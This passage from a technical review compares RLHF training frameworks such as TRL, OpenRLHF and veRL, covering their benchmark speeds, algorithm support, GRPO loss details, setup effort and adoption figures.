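The stated average for 14B models can't be right, because it is higher than every number it averages. Ordinary means don't reproduce the stated figures either. The geometric mean across all twelve configurations is about 1.24.

Hu and colleagues add that OpenRLHF's advantage grows with model size and answer length. For the 14B model it does grow with length, but for the 7B model it peaks at 2K tokens and almost disappears at 8K, where a step took 226.4 seconds in OpenRLHF and 232.4 in veRL. They also credit part of the speedup to DAPO, but both frameworks ran DAPO with the same settings, so it can't explain the difference. The batch size is a more plausible cause. To avoid memory errors, they processed one text per GPU at a time, which may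 have left much of the capacity of the 140 GB GPUs unused in both frameworks.

### NeMo-Aligner's poor result and its scaling

The largest figure in the HybridFlow comparison, a 12.52-fold speedup over NeMo-Aligner, is also the most out of date. NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 generated without a KV cache, so it reprocessed the whole sequence for each new token. With 1,024-token prompts and answers, that takes about 1.6 million token computations per answer instead of about 2,000. GPUs handle such repeated work efficiently, so the slowdown was far smaller than this ratio, but generation still took up to 81.2% of the time in each step.

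NVIDIA then added TensorRT-LLM to NeMo-Aligner to speed up generation. When Shen and colleagues switched it off in a test with 70B models on 96 H100s, a step took 372.2 seconds instead of 53.7, or 6.93 times as long. If the same factor applied to the HybridFlow test, veRL's speed advantage over NeMo-Aligner would shrink from 12.5 times to about 1.8 times. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different GPUs and workloads, but it suggests that most of the gap came from NeMo-Aligner's lack of TensorRT-LLM in the HybridFlow test.

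NeMo-Aligner's scaling results show how much time a user saves by adding GPUs. With a batch of 1,024 rollouts, going from 24 machines to 96 cut the step time from 190.4 to 56.9 seconds, which is 84% of the ideal fourfold speedup. Training became only 2.75 times as fast, while generation became 4.39 times as fast, more than the increase in machines. The extra memory allowed each group of GPUs to process 16 rollouts at a time instead of eight.

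DeepSpeed-Chat's published times show that scaling can vary widely within one framework. Increasing the number of A100s from 8 to 64 cut the reinforcement learning stage from 9 hours to 1.25 for a 13B model, a 7.2-fold speedup, but only from 18 hours to 4 for a 30B model. None of these figures shows that one framework is faster than another, because a slow framework can scale well.

### Independent tests and current versions

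TRL was slower than veRL in the outside measurements from 2025, but the size of the gap varied. Red Hat trained a 1.5B model on mathematics and found its own library 1.42 times as fast as veRL and 11 times as fast as TRL with eight rollouts per prompt. With 32 rollouts, the figures were 1.29 and 12.5. By these results, veRL was roughly eight to ten times as fast as TRL. Red Hat had an interest in its own library winning but not in how the other two ranked, and it gave TRL a separate vLLM server to speed it up. It also expected TRL's speed to double with a pending change that would let TRL's trainer and vLLM share GPUs. TRL now shares GPUs by default.

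By December 2025, Liu and colleagues measured a much smaller gap on a content moderation task, with veRL processing 4,600 tokens per second per GPU and TRL 1,854. TRL may have improved since the earlier measurement, but the model and the texts were also different. On GSM8K, they measured 1,500 for veRL and 730 for TRL. veRL's figure is about three times lower on GSM8K with the same model, probably because the count includes prompt tokens. Moderation prompts are long because they contain both a policy and the content to judge, and a model processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer.

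The independent comparison of veRL and OpenRLHF contradicts OpenRLHF's own. In *RLHFSpec*, the new method was up to 3.01 times as fast as OpenRLHF over a whole run and up to 1.50 times as fast as veRL, which implies that veRL was about twice as fast as OpenRLHF. For generation alone, the implied difference was only about 15%, so most of the gap arose in training. *RLHFSpec* attributes the gap to OpenRLHF's inability to move model weights to CPU memory, which forced it to train with smaller batches. This test used L40S GPUs, which have 48 GB of memory, about a third as much as the H200s in OpenRLHF's test, so high memory use slows a framework far more here.

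However, this explanation is too broad, because OpenRLHF's 2024 launch command already had an option to move the reference and reward models to CPU memory. Part of the difference may therefore come from the settings, and the memory options are worth trying on small GPUs before ruling out OpenRLHF.

By 2026, veRL had become a common baseline for new systems. *psRL* (2026), which avoids reprocessing the text that an agent's rollouts share, reports up to 2.1 times veRL's speed. *ReFlow* (2026) reports 1.07 to 2.06 times the speed of veRL and two asynchronous systems on 8 to 128 GPUs. These results show that veRL's speed can be improved on, but they don't show how veRL compares with TRL or OpenRLHF.

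*ReFlow* reports a measurement useful to anyone running veRL asynchronously. With an 8B model on 32 GPUs, the training GPUs sat idle for 55.8% of each step and the generation GPUs for 3.5%. Assigning more GPUs to generation might have recovered some of the lost time without new software.

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) lists code changes in September or October 2026 for veRL, TRL, OpenRLHF and NeMo RL, NVIDIA's replacement for NeMo-Aligner, so all four are still active. No published benchmark appears to compare their current versions. The newest numbered releases in the table above are veRL 0.4.0, OpenRLHF 0.8.5 and TRL 0.16.0. By autumn 2026, veRL had reached 0.9.1, OpenRLHF 0.11.2 and TRL 1.14. Someone about to spend heavily on GPU time will learn more from a day of testing than from any of these benchmark results.

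### Running a fair test

A fair test holds constant everything that affects what the actor learns. This includes the starting weights, the prompts and their order, the number of answers per prompt, the length limit, the sampling temperature, the batch size, the learning rate and the reward function. For asynchronous runs, it also includes the maximum age of rollouts, since a framework can run faster by training on older ones.

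Settings that affect only speed should be tuned separately for each framework, on the same GPUs and for about the same amount of time. They include where models are placed, the type of parallelism, how many texts each GPU processes at once and the use of CPU memory. Using identical settings favours whichever framework they happen to suit, as the HybridFlow and OpenRLHF tests both illustrate.

Answers should end naturally, at lengths typical of the planned job. Testers also need to log the lengths, because they change as the actor is trained. In Red Hat's runs, the average answer became shorter early in training, so comparing steps 10 to 20 of one run with steps 200 to 210 of another would partly measure the change in answer length.

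The first steps of a run are slow because engines are still compiling and reserving memory. Shen and colleagues left one step out of their timings, *ReFlow* left out five or ten depending on the task, and the HybridFlow and 2025 OpenRLHF tests left out ten. Benchmarks should still report start-up time separately, since it matters for short experiments. *ReFlow* reports a cold start of 369 seconds for a 32B model on 128 GPUs, about a tenth of an hour-long run.

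Several of these tests averaged results over only five steps, enough to detect a twofold difference but not a small one. In NeMo-Aligner's 96-machine test, the standard deviation between steps was 13% of the average. With that much noise, confirming a 3% difference, such as OpenRLHF's lead with the 7B model at 8K tokens, would take about 160 steps per framework. In NeMo-Aligner's 12-machine test, where the standard deviation was 4%, about 15 steps would be enough.

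Finally, the test should plot reward against both the number of updates and elapsed time, as *ReFlow* does. Tokens per second are not enough. *ReFlow* trains on some rollouts more than once and counts every token the trainer processes, so reused rollouts raise its measured speed even if they barely improve the actor. Its plot against time shows that it did reach similar rewards sooner. If two frameworks run the same synchronous algorithm with the same settings, their curves against the number of updates should roughly coincide. If they don't, the frameworks are probably computing different losses or handling the data differently, and the testers need to find the cause before comparing speeds.

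## Algorithms, setup effort and the choices of research groups

A framework's speed matters only if it can run the chosen algorithm. All five can run PPO, but they differ in which other algorithms they offer, and several published comparisons are out of date.

### Which framework supports which algorithm

Of the five, only TRL formally separates stable methods from experimental ones. For the other four, "available" in the table means that the developers list the method as a normal feature but don't promise to keep its interface unchanged.

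| Algorithm | TRL | OpenRLHF | veRL | NeMo-Aligner (retired) | DeepSpeed-Chat (2023 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | experimental | available | available | available | available |
| GRPO | stable | available | available | absent | absent |
| RLOO | stable | available | available | not listed, but has REINFORCE | absent |
| DPO | stable | available | sources disagree | available | absent |
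| KTO | stable | dropped | absent | available | absent |

When TRL reached version 1.0 in March 2026, its stable core included DPO, GRPO and RLOO, and Hugging Face named KTO as a candidate to join them. By August, KTO had lost its experimental label and users could import it from the main package. PPO, the default in OpenRLHF, was still experimental in TRL, so anyone who wants classic RLHF with a critic in TRL is safer pinning the exact version.

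OpenRLHF's developers probably dropped KTO during 2025. The project's 2024 paper listed the method, but Hu and colleagues left it out of the supported methods in their 2025 paper, and it is missing from OpenRLHF's October 2026 feature list. Neither the 2025 paper nor the feature list gives a reason. OpenRLHF still offers DPO and two variants of it, IPO and cDPO.

Sources disagree on whether veRL supports DPO. *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) lists DPO among veRL's algorithms, while Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that veRL had no preference training. They may differ because DPO was only ever an optional recipe. According to ByteDance Seed's *verl 0.8.0* (2026), the recipes moved to a separate repository in January 2026, so that is where to look for it. The answer matters little for most teams, because DPO doesn't use veRL's main strengths.

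NeMo-Aligner had PPO and DPO from its first release. NVIDIA added KTO in version 0.5.0 and REINFORCE in 0.6.0, according to its *Recent Releases of nemo-aligner*. RLOO is REINFORCE with a particular baseline, so the lack of RLOO may be a small gap, but GRPO doesn't appear in any release up to 0.7.0. DeepSpeed-Chat's paper is older than both GRPO and KTO, and the table would not show any methods Microsoft may have added to the code since the paper.

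### One name, different code

Two frameworks can both offer GRPO and still train differently. In OpenRLHF, choosing GRPO changes only how the trainer calculates advantages. A separate setting controls how the trainer applies the penalty for drifting from the reference model. By default, the trainer subtracts this penalty from the reward, as in PPO, whereas GRPO normally adds it to the loss. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* recommends changing both settings together, and changing only one produces a hybrid. OpenRLHF's version of RLOO also includes PPO's clipping, which is not part of the leave-one-out formula.

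TRL uses one GRPO trainer for several published methods, including GSPO, which calculates the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. To reproduce GSPO, Hugging Face tells users to set the ratio to whole answers, turn off the reference penalty and set the clipping bounds to 0.0003 and 0.0004. PPO's usual bound is 0.2, so copying only some of these settings would produce a very different run.

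The averaging of the loss is easier to overlook. Suppose the actor writes two answers to a question, a correct one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 900. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives every token of the correct answer an advantage of +1 and every token of the wrong answer −1. The trainer can average over each answer first and then over the two answers, or it can average over all 1,000 tokens at once:

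| | Per-answer averaging | Per-token averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each token in the correct answer | 1/200 | 1/1,000 |
| Weight of each token in the wrong answer | 1/1,800 | 1/1,000 |
| Total weight of the correct answer | 50% | 10% |
| Total weight of the wrong answer | 50% | 90% |

Under per-answer averaging, the update pushes each token of the wrong answer down a ninth as hard as it pushes each token of the correct answer up. If the wrong answer were twice as long, the push on each of its tokens would halve. This weaker penalty per token can encourage rambling. Per-token averaging removes this effect, but long answers then dominate the update.

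OpenRLHF averages the loss per token by default and offers per-answer averaging as an option. But if each GPU holds only one answer and averages over its tokens before the framework averages across GPUs, the result is per-answer averaging, whatever the setting is called.

Some differences are bugs. OpenRLHF lets users train most weights with Muon, a newer optimizer, and use the older Adam for the rest, including the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, versions before 0.10.2 silently applied Muon's learning rate of 0.02 to the weights trained with Adam, which ruined pretrained embeddings within about 100 steps. The example command in OpenRLHF's training guide sets Adam's rate to 0.0000005, 40,000 times lower.

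### Why vLLM and the trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, vLLM and the trainer can give the same token slightly different probabilities because they use different GPU kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) and sometimes different numerical precision. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. These small errors pass through every layer of the model and affect the token probabilities.

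This undermines an assumption behind PPO and GRPO. In a synchronous run, the ratio ρ should be 1 at the first update after generation, because the weights haven't changed. If the trainer takes the old probabilities from vLLM, ρ already differs slightly from 1. If the trainer recalculates them, ρ starts at 1, but this only hides the problem, because the answers still came from vLLM's slightly different distribution.

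Long answers can make the mismatch much larger. If the trainer gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than vLLM did, its probability would be 2.7 times as high for a 1,000-token answer and about 22,000 times as high for a 10,000-token answer. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

OpenRLHF can correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the trainer's probability divided by vLLM's. Suppose a token has a probability of 20% in the trainer and 2% in vLLM, which gives a weight of 10. By default, OpenRLHF accepts weights between 0.5 and 5 and offers three ways to handle the rest:

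- TIS, the default, moves the weight to the nearest limit, in this case 5.
- ICEPOP sets it to 0, so the token drops out of the update.
- Seq-Mask-TIS takes the geometric mean of the weights across an answer and uses it to decide whether to leave out the whole answer. In the 0.1% example, the mean stays at 1.001 at any length, so the answer would remain.

OpenRLHF added the correction in version 0.8.9, in August 2025. The veRL project's vexact, released in May 2026, tries to prevent the mismatch instead. It generates with the same model definition as the FSDP trainer and uses kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. ByteDance Seed describes it as having zero mismatch. Because vexact replaces vLLM's optimised generation, users should measure how much speed they lose. TRL users should check the GRPO settings of their installed version.

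Logging both probabilities for each token is the most direct way to detect the problem. In a synchronous run, a gap before the first update comes from the mismatch or a bug. In an asynchronous run, the gap also includes the effect of older weights. If the gap grows while the reward falls, turning on a correction is a sensible first test.

### Setting up a run

TRL needs one GPU and an ordinary Python installation. Hugging Face's example GRPO script is ten lines long and trains a half-billion-parameter model on math problems. A single command is enough to run supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO.

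OpenRLHF takes more work to set up. The recommended installation starts from NVIDIA's PyTorch container, a ready-made software environment, and removes four conflicting packages. The user then starts Ray on every machine and submits the training job to it. OpenRLHF's example of a minimal launch command has 39 options, including the number of vLLM engines and the share of GPU memory they may use. Comparing this command with TRL's ten lines is not quite fair, because it trains a 4B reasoning model that writes up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a TRL user would also have to change many defaults for that job.

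veRL also runs on Ray and leaves more components for the user to choose. Each recipe in its separate repository states which version of veRL it needs, so the newest release may be the wrong one for reproducing a paper.

Users needed an NVIDIA account and an access key to download the container for NeMo-Aligner's early releases. Version 0.6.0 required a specific version of Megatron-LM, and NVIDIA told users to use a fixed algorithm for communication between GPUs to keep PPO stable. DeepSpeed-Chat's single script is simpler, but it runs a much older set of methods.

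Upgrading also takes effort. In 2026, OpenRLHF 0.10.2 renamed nearly all its command-line options and removed the old names. For example, `--pretrain` became `--actor.model_name_or_path` in PPO runs. Launch scripts from older papers and tutorials therefore fail until someone updates them. OpenRLHF provides a conversion table for this. TRL's stable core should be safe from such breaks within version 1.

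### Line counts and ratings

Hu and colleagues support their claim that OpenRLHF is easy to use by counting lines of core code. They report 2,378 lines for DeepSpeed-Chat, 8,523 for OpenRLHF, 19,071 for TRL and 32,325 for veRL.

These numbers are weak evidence of ease of use. By this measure DeepSpeed-Chat would be the easiest of the four, though it also does the least. OpenRLHF is short partly because it relies on Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed, whose code isn't in the count. Users still have to deal with failures in those libraries, and Hu and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

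TRL's codebase is long partly by design. It covers more than 75 methods, and Hugging Face deliberately repeats code, so large parts of GRPO and RLOO match almost line for line. The repetition adds thousands of lines but lets a researcher change one algorithm without affecting another. Counting the files someone must read and edit to change the loss would be a better test than counting lines.

Hugging Face rated TRL's rivals when it released version 1.0. It has an obvious interest in the result, and some ratings need correcting:

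| Feature | TRL | OpenRLHF | veRL | Correction or later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup burden | low | high | very high | OpenRLHF and veRL both need Ray and an inference engine for RL |
| Models that read images | yes | no | yes | OpenRLHF has supported them since version 0.10 |
| LoRA | yes | yes | yes | OpenRLHF's PPO trainer, which also runs GRPO and RLOO, does not support it |
| Preference training | DPO, KTO and others | DPO only | none | OpenRLHF also has IPO and cDPO; Griggs and Moritz list DPO for veRL |
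| Largest scale | several machines, no built-in tensor parallelism | Ray, DeepSpeed and vLLM | Megatron, tested at 671B | OpenRLHF now also recommends Molt |

OpenRLHF supports LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, reward models and DPO, but not for reinforcement learning, where memory is tightest, so the LoRA entry is the one most likely to mislead someone with few GPUs. The developers have tested image support only with Qwen3.5, and it does not work with PPO's critic, so users have to choose GRPO, RLOO or another method without a critic.

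Griggs and Moritz were developing their own library at the time of their comparison, but they judged OpenRLHF more favorably, calling it easy to use and fast. They recommended veRL for large models and strict performance requirements, but warned that its focus on speed makes it somewhat less flexible. They also wrote that TRL did not natively support training in which a model acts over several turns in an arbitrary environment, but this is out of date because TRL's GRPO trainer had gained support for custom environments by March 2026.

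### What research groups chose

Public records often show which framework a group used but rarely why. One exception is Liu and colleagues at Meta, who ran their speed test of veRL and TRL to choose between the two.

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) appear to have switched from OpenRLHF to veRL. In January 2025, OpenRLHF announced that they had used its framework to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 training on small models. ByteDance Seed lists SimpleRL-Zoo, a later project from the same university, as built with veRL. Neither project gives a reason for the switch, but speed is a plausible one, given the HybridFlow paper's results.

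ProRL, a project on unusually long reinforcement learning runs, may have switched from veRL to OpenRLHF. ByteDance Seed lists the original as a veRL project, while OpenRLHF provides a training script for ProRL V2. That script could be a later reproduction, so it is weak evidence of a switch. ProRL V2 used a variant of REINFORCE++, a critic-free method introduced by OpenRLHF's lead developer. veRL also supports REINFORCE++, so the algorithm alone would not have required a switch.

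Model size probably limited Mind Lab's choice of framework. In December 2025 the group used veRL and Megatron to train a trillion-parameter model with GRPO and LoRA on 64 H800 GPUs. Full training at 16 bytes per parameter would need about 16 terabytes of memory, but 64 GPUs with 80 GB each have only about 5. The group therefore needed LoRA and a trainer that could split a very large model across GPUs, and OpenRLHF does not offer LoRA for reinforcement learning.

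ByteDance's use of veRL for DAPO is less informative, because the company built the framework. Carnegie Mellon University chose OpenRLHF for a language-processing course in spring 2025, which suggests that the teachers found it suitable for beginners, though OpenRLHF's announcement doesn't give their reasons. OpenRLHF's developers also list Allen AI and Berkeley's Starling team, which both work on aligning language models, as users, but don't say which projects used it or in which version.

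Lists of corporate users are even harder to interpret, because an entry may mean that a company trains its main models with the framework or only that one team there once tried it. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, NVIDIA and Meituan have all appeared on the lists for both OpenRLHF and veRL.

### Downloads and stars

Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison also included GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and download counts from PyPI, the main Python package index. The September 2025 star counts come from Griggs and Moritz.

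| Framework | Monthly downloads, March 2026 | Stars, September 2025 | Stars, March 2026 | Growth in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 15,300 | 17,800 | 16% |
| veRL | 101,600 | 12,900 | 20,200 | 57% |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 7,800 | 9,200 | 18% |

TRL had about 830 times as many PyPI downloads as OpenRLHF, but downloads don't show how many people used each library for RLHF. Other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, build on TRL, and many TRL users only do supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Automated tests can also download a package repeatedly. Researchers who modify OpenRLHF or veRL often copy the source code from GitHub, which PyPI doesn't count, and a single download can serve a run on hundreds of GPUs.

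Stars show attention, and people rarely withdraw them when they stop using a project. Growth in stars since September 2025 is more informative than the totals, and it suggests that interest was shifting towards veRL. The number of contributors is a better guide to how easily a project could survive losing a few developers. In September 2025, Griggs and Moritz counted 391 contributors for TRL, 351 for veRL and 79 for OpenRLHF.
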